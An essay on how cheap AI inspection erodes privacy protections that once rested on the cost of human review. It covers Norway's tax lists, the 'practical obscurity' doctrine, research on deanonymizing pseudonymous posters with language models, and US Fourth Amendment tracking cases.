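# Safeguards That Relied on Costly Human Review, and What Happens When AI Makes Inspection Cheap

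## How the cost of looking works as a safeguard

Many protections against police, employers, opponents in court and curious neighbours depend partly on the cost of human inspection. Somebody had to read the file, follow the suspect or check the ledger, and that person's time cost money. Legislatures and courts wrote their rules when inspection was expensive, mostly without mentioning the cost. AI systems that read text and records very cheaply therefore change how those rules work, even where nobody amends them.

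Norway's tax lists became easy to inspect without any help from AI. The country has made its citizens' tax details public since the middle of the nineteenth century. *Taxes on the Internet* (Slemrod, Thoresen and Bø, 2013) describes how a curious citizen used to go to the local tax office or city hall during the three weeks after the lists came out and look through a book that gave each local taxpayer's income, wealth and tax. The three economists have no count of the visitors, but they infer that there were few, because only people with time to spare or a strong wish to know would have made the trip. In the autumn of 2001, a national newspaper put the lists for the whole country on its website, and its competitors followed.

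Norwegian law let people see what their neighbours earned, but most incomes stayed private because looking them up meant a trip to the tax office. That changed when the records went online in 2001. Perez-Truglia (2016), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, reports that about 921,000 users ran 17 million searches in 2013, in a country of some 4 million adults. They were not mainly looking up celebrities, since heavily visited profiles drew less than 3% of the visits in a sample of traffic to one of the sites. The gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians widened by 29% after 2001, while Germany, which Perez-Truglia used as a comparison, showed no such shift. Online access may also have had a benefit. Slemrod and colleagues found that business owners reported roughly 3% more income in the places where the web had made the biggest difference to access, which is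 consistent with less tax evasion.

Norway later introduced a written rule to limit searches, as the trip had once done. From 2011 people had to log in to search, but they still made 17 million searches in 2013. From 2014 taxpayers could see who had looked them up, and searches fell to just over 2 million, a drop of 89% by the tax agency's count, according to newsinenglish.no's *Tax lists released, snooping reduced*. The same article mentions firms that would search on a customer's behalf for 100 to 200 kroner ($12 to $24 at the time), so anonymous searches were still possible. The tax agency's current page, Skatteetaten's *Search the tax lists*, describes a legally required log and a limit of 500 people's details per user per month.

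### Latent constraints and explicit safeguards

The legal scholar Harry Surden developed a vocabulary for such cases in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He starts from Lawrence Lessig's idea that law, markets, social norms and the physical and technical state of the world (which Surden calls "structure") all regulate behaviour by making some conduct more costly. Some structural barriers, such as fences and encryption, are explicit because somebody put them there to keep others out. Others, which Surden calls latent structural constraints, are by-products of what technology happens to make difficult. A latent constraint, for short, is a limit on conduct that nobody enacted and that holds only because the conduct is costly or difficult. An explicit safeguard is a protection stated in a law, standard, contract or technical design, and it holds whatever inspection costs.

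One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. Court records are public and often contain social security numbers and financial details. To find such a detail, a stranger once had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and search thousands of pages by eye. People occasionally did this, but nobody did it routinely or on a whim. Searchable court websites made the trip and the manual search unnecessary.

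A protection like this can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Surden borrows an account of rights from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who held that one person has a right when others have a duty to refrain from something. If a cost makes others refrain about as reliably as a law would, the person has something that works like a right. Repealing a law takes a vote, and everybody can see afterwards that people have lost a right, but a cost can fall without a vote. People also have little reason to look into the matter beforehand, because while the barrier holds there is no bad conduct to complain about.

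This safeguard also tends to disappear abruptly. A high enough cost stops nearly everyone from looking, but that protection ends entirely when the cost is gone. A law deters only some people, because it leaves the forbidden act possible and threatens a penalty.

A legislature may have left conduct unregulated because it was happy to allow it. Surden answers that silence is weak evidence of such a decision, but concedes that it is often unclear whether the legislature made one, and that whether the paper court file protected a genuine privacy interest is itself a question of policy. Norway is a harder case than the court file because its lawmakers had chosen publicity, although an earlier newsinenglish.no report said they had not foreseen exposure on the scale of the internet. Latent constraints are also crude, since having to visit the courthouse deterred historians as well as identity thieves.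 The end of a latent constraint is therefore a good reason to make a decision that nobody made before, but it doesn't show that the old level of protection was right.

Generative AI is now producing the same pattern in reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that US law broadly permits reverse engineering and has relied on its difficulty to keep it apart from plain copying. Wine, which lets Windows programs run on other systems, took fifteen years to reach its first stable version, giving Microsoft a long head start. Reverse engineering is now much easier. A hardware engineer spent about a day tracing by hand how an old signal generator checked its licence keys, while an AI coding agent, given one hint, wrote a working key generator in about an hour.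 The statutes have not changed, and Mandel and colleagues write that the new balance between makers and copiers "reflects no considered policy".

### Three jobs that costly attention did

Saying that inspection used to be expensive runs together three effects, which can end at different times.

Expense limited how much anyone inspected. In the case of court files and tax books, this limit protected everyone in the records about equally, including people with something to hide.

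Expense also made inspectors choose. Someone who can afford to read forty files out of ten thousand wants a reason for each of the forty, such as a tip, a complaint or a figure that does not add up. Online pseudonyms show what happens when the need to choose goes away. Researchers have known for decades how to work out who is behind an anonymous record, yet most people posting under invented names stayed safe. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give the reason: the work took either neatly structured data or hours of a skilled investigator's time, and investigators kept those hours for high-value targets. Their own AI agent, which reads a user's posts and searches the web for a matching person, costs between $1 and $4 per profile. At that price an investigator hardly needs a reason to pick one user over another. (Scarcity never made the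 choice a fair one. An inspector could pick targets out of prejudice as well as on evidence.)

Finally, costly inspection meant that a person read the record before anyone acted on it, and that person could judge context. Surden imagines a school principal who confiscates an illicit magazine from a student and carries it away in a briefcase. If the magazine had a radio tag, a passer-by with a tag reader could learn that it was in the briefcase but not how it got there. A colleague who learned of it in conversation would probably ask. Human readers also get context wrong, and Surden grants that someone who saw the principal holding the magazine might draw the same wrong conclusion, but they catch some errors. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 scientists, whose names the publisher had removed, it put names to 11 of them. The researchers then compared the matches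 with the transcripts and found that two did not fit.

In Norway, newspaper websites let people look up as much as they wanted, without having to choose what to look up. A person still read each result, but AI can do that too.

### When an inspector reads a file

A small model makes the effect of cost easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a file contains something the inspector wants, *V* the value of finding it and *c* the cost of reading the file. The inspector reads when

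*p* × *V* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *V*.

Suppose finding something in a file is worth $500. If it costs $20 of somebody's time to read the file, reading it is worthwhile only if the chance of finding something is at least one in 25. If a machine can read it for $0.02, the chance need only be one in 25,000.

Suppose one in a thousand of a million files contains a find worth $500. Reading all of them by hand at $20 a file costs $20 million and turns up only $500,000 worth of finds, so nobody does it. To break even, an inspector needs evidence that a particular file is forty times as likely as the average one to contain a find. This requirement works much like a legal standard of suspicion, though no statute set it. At $0.02 a file, reading the whole million costs only $20,000. Exhaustive inspection, the examination of every item in a set, is then the sensible policy, and the inspector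 no longer needs grounds to suspect anyone.

The inequality includes the value to the inspector, *V*, but not the discomfort or harm to the person in the file. When *V* is large, cost protects very little. If a find is worth $50,000, a $20 reading pays at odds of one in 2,500. The cost of inspection therefore mostly protected ordinary people and never did much for celebrities, dissidents or big companies.

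The single figure *c* also lumps together four different costs:

- collecting, which means getting hold of the record;
- reading, which means working out what is in it;
- verifying, which means checking that an apparent find is real;
- acting, which means sending the letter, bringing the charge or holding the hearing.

Technologies have made collecting records and reading them easier at different times. Court websites and Norway's online lists made records easy to collect. AI mainly reduces the effort of reading them, and it has its largest effects where the records are already available. For example, the posts that Lermen and colleagues used had been on public forums for years.

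The cost of verifying has fallen much less than the cost of reading. Suppose the $0.02 machine reading marks 5% of files as suspicious, and a person then spends $20 checking each of those. Checking adds an average of $1 per file, fifty times the cost of reading it, and raises the break-even chance from 0.004% to about 0.2%. The search of a million files now costs $1,020,000 and finds at most $500,000 worth, so it loses money. The inspector can make it profitable again by skipping the human check, at least if the inspector doesn't have to pay for mistakes. Cheap reading thus creates pressure to cut the one task that still requires expensive human attention, which is judging context. Mandel and colleagues see a related gap among people who modify their own devices, where making a change has become easy but judging whether it is safe has not. One owner had an AI agent build a tool that changes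 the output of a solar inverter, with a warning that the code was unreviewed.

AI makes documents easier to write as well as easier to inspect, and the two changes affect different people. AI can produce more complaints, applications, legal filings and manuscripts than officials and editors can handle. These reviewers used to be protected by the effort of writing, which limited how much people filed. Easier inspection instead gives inspectors more capacity and removes the protection that the effort of reading gave to the people in the records. An overwhelmed office may well turn to machine reading to cope, and then both problems occur together, but they need different remedies. A filing fee may help with a flood of applications, but it does nothing for someone whose old file has just become worth reading.

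### Four measures of accuracy

The usefulness of an automated inspection depends on how often it is wrong and whether it errs by flagging too much or by missing too much. A flag is an item that the inspection marks as a possible violation or error. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Recall is the share of true violations, or of relevant items, that it finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true violations or relevant items. The base rate is the share of all items, flagged or not, that are true violations.

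Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, after removing the direct identifiers from their profiles. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly. Recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%, and precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%. But all 338 had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so every user had a match, a base rate of 100%. The researchers acknowledge that these users were also easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym. Where few users have a match, most of the same tool's guesses will be wrong, so a precision figure from one setting does not carry over to another.

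AI can also do part of the verification. In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles by using software to pick likely candidates by similarity, then a language model to reason about which candidate, if any, was the same person. Adding the reasoning step raised recall from 4.4% to 45.1% at 99% precision. The cost of verification is therefore falling too, though from a higher level and less evenly.

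### If looking were free

A useful test of whether an existing rule depends on scarce attention is to ask whether the people who wrote it would have set the same limit if looking took no time or effort.

Attorney–client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of an opponent's hands, mostly doesn't rely on review being expensive. In *Upjohn Company et al. v. United States et al.* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court said the privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication" between the two, because a lawyer who does not know the facts cannot give sound advice. That reasoning applies however much it costs to read the communications. If anything, clients would need the privilege more if they knew an opponent could read every message cheaply. Cost does affect how the privilege operates, since somebody has to sort the protected papers from the rest.

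The case for capping depositions, by contrast, rests mostly on cost. A deposition is a session in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and the US federal rules limit both the number and the length of them. When the federal courts' rules committee proposed changes to the deposition rule and several related ones, the aim, according to the U.S. Courts (1999) record, was to reduce cost and make the exchange of evidence more efficient while keeping the policy of full disclosure. Markowitz Herbold's *Federal Deposition Practice New Time Limits*, a law firm's article, reports that survey work behind the changes had found that depositions cost about twice as much as document production in an average case. Even if depositions were free, there would still be some reason for a cap, because a deposition takes up a day of the witness's time, and software that summarises the transcript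 in seconds doesn't change that.

Audit sampling fails the test most clearly because its standard explicitly depends on cost. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Its *AS 2315* lets auditors test a selection of transactions and accept some uncertainty about the rest. It justifies this by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If that balance does not justify the uncertainty, the only alternative under the standard is to examine all the data.

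The test is harder to apply when a rule's makers left no reasons. Mandel and colleagues note that courts rarely say they expect reverse engineering to stay difficult, although the doctrine makes little sense without that expectation. The test also applies to rules that grant access instead of limiting it, though the answer there may be uncomfortable. Norway's nineteenth-century lawmakers opened the tax books to anyone who came to look, and nobody can say whether they would have done so if looking had taken no effort.

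## Public facts protected by being hard to find

Practical obscurity is the protection a fact has when it is lawfully available to everyone but hard to find or connect with other facts. The term entered American law through a dispute over one man's criminal record.

In the 1970s a CBS journalist was investigating Medico Industries, a Pennsylvania company that had won defence contracts, allegedly in return for contributions to a congressman, Daniel Flood. The state's crime commission had described the firm as a legitimate business dominated by organised-crime figures. The journalist used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, to ask the FBI for its "rap sheets" on the four Medico brothers, which summarised their arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The lawsuit began in 1979 and two of the brothers died while it was under way, according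 to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the press group the case is named after. The FBI released the dead brothers' files but refused to release that of Charles Medico, who was still alive.

A federal appeals court sided with the journalists, finding no privacy interest in a compilation of records that local agencies would release one by one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* (1989). The justices accepted that arrests and convictions are public events, but saw "a vast difference" between the records someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

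Part of the difference is effort. A person searching courthouses has to guess which counties to visit, while a person with access to the FBI's file needs only a name. Another part is time, since the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, long after most people would have forgotten the events in it. The Court also pointed out that 47 of the 50 states placed substantial restrictions on access to criminal-history summaries, although the individual events in them were public. Because most states had already decided to treat the compilation differently from its parts, this is a stronger case than the paper court file, where nobody can tell whether lawmakers meant to protect anything.

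The holding is categorical, so an agency may refuse any outsider's request for a private citizen's rap sheet without weighing the circumstances. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but doubted the categorical rule. In guidance to federal agencies, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) extended the reasoning well beyond rap sheets. It also highlighted the opinion's argument that if the facts were freely available, nobody would need FOIA to get them. Under the decision, a requester's purpose no longer counts, so a reporter investigating corruption has no better claim than a curious neighbour. Disclosure serves the public interest only if the record sheds light on how an agency does its job.

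The ruling limits only what federal agencies must hand over. Davis (2001), in *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*, repeats an example from the FOIA specialist Harry Hammitt. A news organisation could lawfully send reporters to courthouses around the country, type up the criminal records and build a searchable database. In 1989 the cost of the reporters made that unlikely. Where courts have since put their records online, an AI agent could do much of the work.

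### Obscurity as a matter of degree

The fullest theory of the idea comes from a law professor and a philosopher, Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*. They hold that information is to some degree safe when it is hard to obtain or understand. Hartzog had earlier worked out, with Frederic Stutzman, four factors that make information online easy to discover and comprehend:

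- search visibility, or whether a search turns it up;
- unprotected access, or whether anyone can open it without a password or permission;
- identification, or whether a reader can tell whom it concerns;
- clarity, or whether an outsider can make sense of it.

Information is obscure when at least one of the four factors is missing. A post on a site that search engines don't list lacks search visibility, and a remark that only old friends would understand lacks clarity.

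An obscure fact differs from a secret because anyone who tries hard enough can find it. Obscurity is also broader than anonymity, which concerns only identification. A post can be obscure or famous whether or not its author is named.

The theory that obscurity protects public facts assumes that people without much motive or money give up when finding something out takes effort. Norway's tax lists support this, since searches fell sharply once taxpayers could see who had looked them up. Hartzog and Selinger concede that a determined enemy will still find the information, so obscurity only makes discovery less likely.

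AI affects the four factors unequally. Language models can read and connect information with little effort, which weakens clarity and identification as barriers, and an agent that browses the web can reach pages that an ordinary search would miss. Passwords and encryption still prevent AI from reading material it can't open. They are explicit safeguards, while the other barriers have mostly been latent constraints.

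### What language models can work out

Lermen and colleagues, whose agent identified Hacker News users by name, also ran three larger tests in which they knew the right answers. In each, the software had to find the same person in a pool of candidates or abstain. They compared the software with an adaptation of the best-known older method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

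| What the software had to match | People sought | Candidates | Found at 99% precision | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' earlier and later comments, a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

The film test is the fairest comparison because the old and new methods both worked from the same lists of films, ratings and dates. It also shows the smallest gain. In the other two tests, the language models could draw on much more of what people had written, which accounts for some of their lead. People who revealed more were much easier to find. At 90% precision, the software found 3.1% of the film fans who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

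A larger pool of candidates makes a person only modestly harder to identify. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million, though that estimate is quite uncertain.

Every person in these tests again had a match to find. A formula shows what happens to precision when fewer people do. Let *m* be the share of people who have a match, *R* the recall, *W* the share of matchable people for whom the software picks the wrong candidate, and *F* the false-positive rate, here the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

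precision = *m* × *R* / (*m* × *R* + *m* × *W* + (1 − *m*) × *F*).

For the Reddit comments, Lermen and colleagues calculate that the software could keep 90% precision and still find 9% of the matchable people even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This is hard to accept, because *F*, the rate at which the software wrongly matches people who have no match, could be no higher than about one in a million, and they had only 5,000 such people to test. A single wrong match would have cut precision to about 4%. They also note that their estimates vary widely when matches are rare. The results are therefore good evidence that software can identify someone who posts a lot from a pool that contains that person, but weak evidence that it can search a population of mostly unmatchable strangers without naming many of the wrong people.

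The LinkedIn test was biased in both directions. It again relied on people who had publicly linked their accounts, which made them easy targets, but it also used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger models have since replaced.

Software can also infer private facts about an author without identifying them. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three programs that infer personal traits from ordinary posts. On 269 invented users, the programs got between 87% and 89% of answers right across eight traits, including income, occupation and place of birth. The test was lenient, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. The researchers then tested the programs on the real comment histories of 208 Reddit users, this time only for age and sex. Their own program was right about age for 80.8% of users and about sex for 88.5%, though random guessing would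 get sex right half the time. A simpler program that processed each history all at once scored higher overall, but it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. All three programs ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) tested models on 48 invented X accounts and the real accounts of survey participants. Accuracy varied markedly between models, traits and datasets. Results were worse for profiles with little in them, and both GPT models failed to infer the socioeconomic status of users who had no profile picture or followed nobody.

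### The argument for a right to obscurity

Hartzog and Selinger describe their concept as fundamentally descriptive, so an argument for a legal right has to add a claim about value. It runs roughly like this:

1. The effort of finding things out keeps most people from learning most facts about each other.
2. People need that protection in order to speak freely, form relationships, join protests and live down old mistakes.
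3. AI is removing the effort, although no legislature decided that it should.
4. Individuals can't restore the protection by themselves.
5. The law should therefore keep some public facts hard to find or to compile.

Evidence from Norway and elsewhere supports the claim about effort well. A New York case bears on the claim about value. Nassau County posted the names and photographs of people arrested for drunk driving on an online "Wall of Shame". According to Hartzog and Selinger, a judge ruled in 2008 that the county had gone too far, even though the arrests were public record. The judge accepted that publicising arrests had a legitimate purpose, but objected to the reach and permanence of a website that employers and landlords could consult indefinitely. However, obscurity also protects conduct that should not be protected, such as the tax evasion that Norway's online lists may have reduced.

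The experiments indicate that AI is removing the effort needed to find these facts, at least for people who write a lot. The evidence on whether people can protect themselves is mixed. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) studies users who talk to a chatbot through an intermediary service to hide their identity. In its test set of more than 175,000 conversations from over 25,000 users, rewriting the text to disguise its author made a negligible difference to re-identification.

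Khan and colleagues' findings are more encouraging. In the Reddit histories, their program typically cited about 3% of a user's posts as evidence for an inference, and removing those posts lowered its success much more than removing the same number at random. A user with such a tool could delete those posts and keep the rest. However, a language model that saw only the cited posts got 51.9% of answers right, compared with 84.6% for the full program, so some of the evidence probably lies elsewhere in the history. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people hold.

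#### Free speech

These facts are true and lawfully available, so a law against repeating them looks like censorship. Three months after the rap-sheet decision, the Supreme Court held that Florida could not punish a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name it had taken from a police report. If a newspaper may publish that name, it is hard to see how a state could forbid someone from compiling old drunk-driving arrests.

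Defenders of obscurity can answer that a government doesn't silence anyone by declining to release its own files. In 1999 the Court refused to strike down on its face a California law that released arrestees' addresses for journalism, scholarship and certain other purposes but not for commercial use. Hartzog and Selinger add that the measures they favour leave the original in place. Europe's "right to be forgotten", for example, lets people have certain links removed from search results, but the page stays online.

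These replies work well for records held by a government, but they do much less about private compilers, such as the data brokers who sell personal profiles, sometimes to the police. Private compilers have gained the most from being able to read records at low cost, and in the United States they also have the strongest free-speech defence. A general right to obscurity would therefore be weakest against the compilers from whom people now most need protection.

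#### Open courts

Courts keep their records open so that the public can check on the courts, and records that nobody can find are of little use for that. Davis warns that, taken literally, the 1989 decision makes any public document private if it is hard enough to find. As agencies moved their files onto computers, more of those files could count as compilations. Obscurity is also unfair because it leaves the records available to companies that can pay people to visit courthouses, but not to ordinary citizens.

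Checking on a judge means reading all of that judge's cases, while checking on a defendant means finding every case that names them, so a court could perhaps make the first search easy and the second hard. But this would hinder researchers who want to know whether judges treat repeat offenders consistently, because they have to follow individual defendants from case to case. Removing names from published judgments might protect defendants while still allowing scrutiny of judges. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models struggled to re-identify people in anonymised court decisions, but that finding predates today's models.

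#### Exposing wrongdoing

The Medico case is the best argument against the rule it produced. The journalist suspected that a firm with criminal connections was buying defence contracts from a congressman. The Court said that Charles Medico's rap sheet would disclose nothing "directly" about the congressman's behaviour or about how the Defense Department awarded its contracts. Davis objects that records about private people often do show how a government works, and that the Court's division between information about individuals and information about government doesn't fit real files. He reviewed more than 60 later rulings and found that judges read the public interest narrowly. One court treated the public interest as insubstantial unless the requester had compelling evidence that the agency was breaking the law and needed the record to confirm or refute that evidence, but a reporter often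 needs the record to get such evidence.

Making records hard to find keeps out idle searchers but lets in determined ones, whatever their purpose. Defenders of obscurity usually reply that investigative reporters can still get through, but so can stalkers. A written rule can require people to state their purpose, as California's address law did, but the 1989 decision forbids agencies to ask. The case for protecting some compiled records is strong, but I think the case for letting a reporter with a good reason see them is at least as strong.

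### When the hidden fact is a defect

Old software flaws are a hard case for anyone who regrets the loss of obscurity. Anyone can read the Firefox browser's source code, but flaws could go unnoticed because nobody had time to read all of it closely enough. These flaws had practical obscurity, meaning they were lawfully available but hard to find. That obscurity made users safer as long as attackers didn't have time to find the flaws either.

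In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws in software that only selected companies would get it, to scan and fix their own code. The security technologist Schneier (2026) reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities and has fixed them all, so attackers can no longer use them. Fixing a flaw in code is plainly better than making it hard to find again, because someone else could still find it. This remedy isn't available for a person's old conviction, which contains nothing to repair.

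The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1989 that rap sheets were sometimes wrong or incomplete, and sometimes included information about other people with similar names. When a mistaken entry is hard to find, neighbours are unlikely to see it, but the police and courts that use the file still will. Correcting the entry protects the person from all of them, and AI could help find such mistakes by making records easier to check.

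Repair takes time, so hiding a flaw until the fix is ready can make sense. Anthropic's restricted release worked that way in principle. Schneier doubts that it gained much time, because the UK's AI Security Institute found a comparable ability in GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. The company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. Many systems can't be patched, and the owners of many others never install patches. Schneier also thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it. He expects a more dangerous period at first, but expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run.

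Schneier then extends the argument to other systems of rules. A tax code resembles a program whose vulnerabilities are loopholes and whose hackers are lawyers and accountants, so AI should be able to search it in the same way. Environmental and food-safety rules could be next. He is confident that the big investment banks are already searching tax codes in secret, but he offers no evidence and admits that nobody knows how many loopholes they would find. However many there are, he argues, they would be harder to fix than software vulnerabilities. A software company can issue a patch within days and has good reason to, while a legislature usually needs years to amend a tax code, and the people who profit from a loophole lobby to keep it open. The carried-interest loophole in US tax law has been publicly known for decades, and successive administrations have tried and failed to close it.

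## Police surveillance and the cost of following people

When a practical barrier disappears, legislatures are often slow to act, but American courts have sometimes replaced it with a legal one. Their clearest attempt concerns the tracking of people's movements. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police generally need a warrant for a search, and a judge may issue one only on probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The amendment places no limit on police actions that don't count as searches. Since 1967 the main test for whether something is a search has been whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

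In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their journeys on public roads. Police had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and followed its signal from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The beeper made the car harder to lose, but officers still had to drive after it. The Court left open whether different constitutional rules might apply to technology that could watch any citizen around the clock.

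The Supreme Court returned to the question in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices called this a search, but they disagreed about why. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, reasoned instead that the same surveillance without GPS would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Long surveillance had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people reasonably expected the police not to do it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had also joined the trespass opinion, agreed that long-term tracking invades privacy, which made five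 votes for that view. Bankston and Soltani (2014) point out in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* that Alito gave no figures for the cost. He also set no time limit, except to say that the police had surely crossed the line before four weeks.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) applied this reasoning to records that already existed. Police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to over seven days. Justice Elena Kagan later summarised the decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), noting that people carry their phones nearly everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices. With phone records, police can also look back at the movements of someone they had not chosen to follow beforehand, which they cannot do with GPS tracking. Two cases from the 1970s had held that people lose their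 expectation of privacy in records they hand to a bank or a telephone company. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court declined to extend this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, to phone location. The justices did not decide whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant.

### The price of an hour's tracking

Bankston and Soltani supplied the figures Alito had left out. They assumed that federal agents wanted to follow a car continuously and in secret, and they put an agent's time at $50 an hour.

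| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The GPS total is so low because nobody has to be on duty while the device tracks the car. Two agents spend an hour installing the device and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service costs $40 a month. Tailing the same car for four weeks with five vehicles costs 770 times the GPS total.

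Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb, that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost before. The rule fits the cases well. A beeper cuts the cost of covert pursuit by a factor of only about 2.6, and the Court allowed its use on public roads. Over four weeks, GPS cuts the cost of beeper tracking by a factor of nearly 300, and five justices thought that tracking of that length invaded privacy. Courts could also apply the rule without guessing what ordinary people believe about police methods. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

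The rule also has odder results. On Bankston and Soltani's figures, following a beeper costs $200 for installation and removal plus $105 an hour, while GPS costs a flat $240. The beeper becomes ten times as expensive after about 21 hours, so GPS tracking would pass the test for an afternoon but fail it for a full day. Devices that imitate a cell tower to locate nearby phones would mostly pass, because agents have to drive around with them at $105 an hour. A series of smaller savings might pass too, if courts compare each technique only with the one before it. Two successive fivefold cost reductions make tracking 25 times cheaper, but neither reaches the tenfold threshold. Bankston and Soltani avoid this for phones by placing GPS and phone tracking in the same generation, which leaves judges to decide where a generation begins.

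Their figures also leave out the cost of reviewing locations, which AI reduces more than the cost of collecting them. An agency that already holds the movements of a million phones pays nothing more for collection when AI replaces human reviewers, so a test based on collection costs would miss the change. Even so, mass collection would already fail the test, since the cost per person approaches zero as the number of people grows. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock Safety's camera network scans 20 billion vehicles a month and feeds the scans into a searchable national database.

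### Restoring an earlier balance

Bankston and Soltani built on a theory that the law professor Orin Kerr had published shortly before the *Jones* decision. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, tries to explain why search law looks so inconsistent. For example, police need a warrant to search a home but not a car, and to point a heat sensor at a house but not to photograph it from an aeroplane. Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Each new tool then shifts the balance between them, and judges adjust the rules to restore it. In Kerr's account, judges tighten protection when a new police tool, such as the heat sensor, makes evidence much easier to get, and loosen it when a new tool for committing crimes, such as the car, makes evidence much harder to get.

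Surden's account of latent constraints leads to similar advice for legislatures, but Kerr assigns the task to courts. He argues that the Supreme Court should usually wait until a technology and its uses have stabilized, because judges can't know before then what rule would restore the old balance.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, objects in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011) that the theory leaves open which balance to restore. His example is the heat-sensor case, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). In the eighteenth century, someone standing in the road could tell from the smoke of its fires which part of a house was warm. Restoring that balance would have let the police use the sensor without a warrant, yet the Court required one. Slobogin also objects that Kerr's description of the theory would have fitted either result in *Jones*, and that the theory ties people to the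 worries of an earlier age. Someone who knows the history of modern police states may fear the compiling of data more than a colonist would have.

In a passage that Bankston and Soltani quote, Kerr replied that judges need not go back to 1791 and can use any reference point before the technological change. This answers the complaint about an earlier age fairly well, but it strengthens the complaint about the baseline because it gives judges more baselines to choose from.

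The disagreement over phone records shows how much the theory of equilibrium-adjustment leaves open. Bankston and Soltani conclude that phone tracking of any length clearly needs protection. Kerr thinks *Carpenter* was wrong because cell-tower records were not precise enough to call for an adjustment, according to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his 2025 book. Yet he cites the case as proof that equilibrium-adjustment is now the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", as Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports. The review calls the theory "virtually unfalsifiable" because courts can claim to follow it whether they keep the old rule or change it. The theory predicts the direction of any adjustment, but it gives judges little help in deciding whether a particular change is large enough to call for one.

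### The geofence case

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage showed him apparently talking on a mobile phone as he approached. The police had no suspect, so they applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify whose phones were inside a boundary drawn on a map. Google held the data because more than 500 million people had switched on Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

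The warrant laid down three steps:

1. Google gave the police data, without names, on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, outside the boundary as well as inside it.
3. The police narrowed the list again, to three, and Google supplied names and contact details.

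One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who argued that the police had carried out an unconstitutional search. The government replied that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search.

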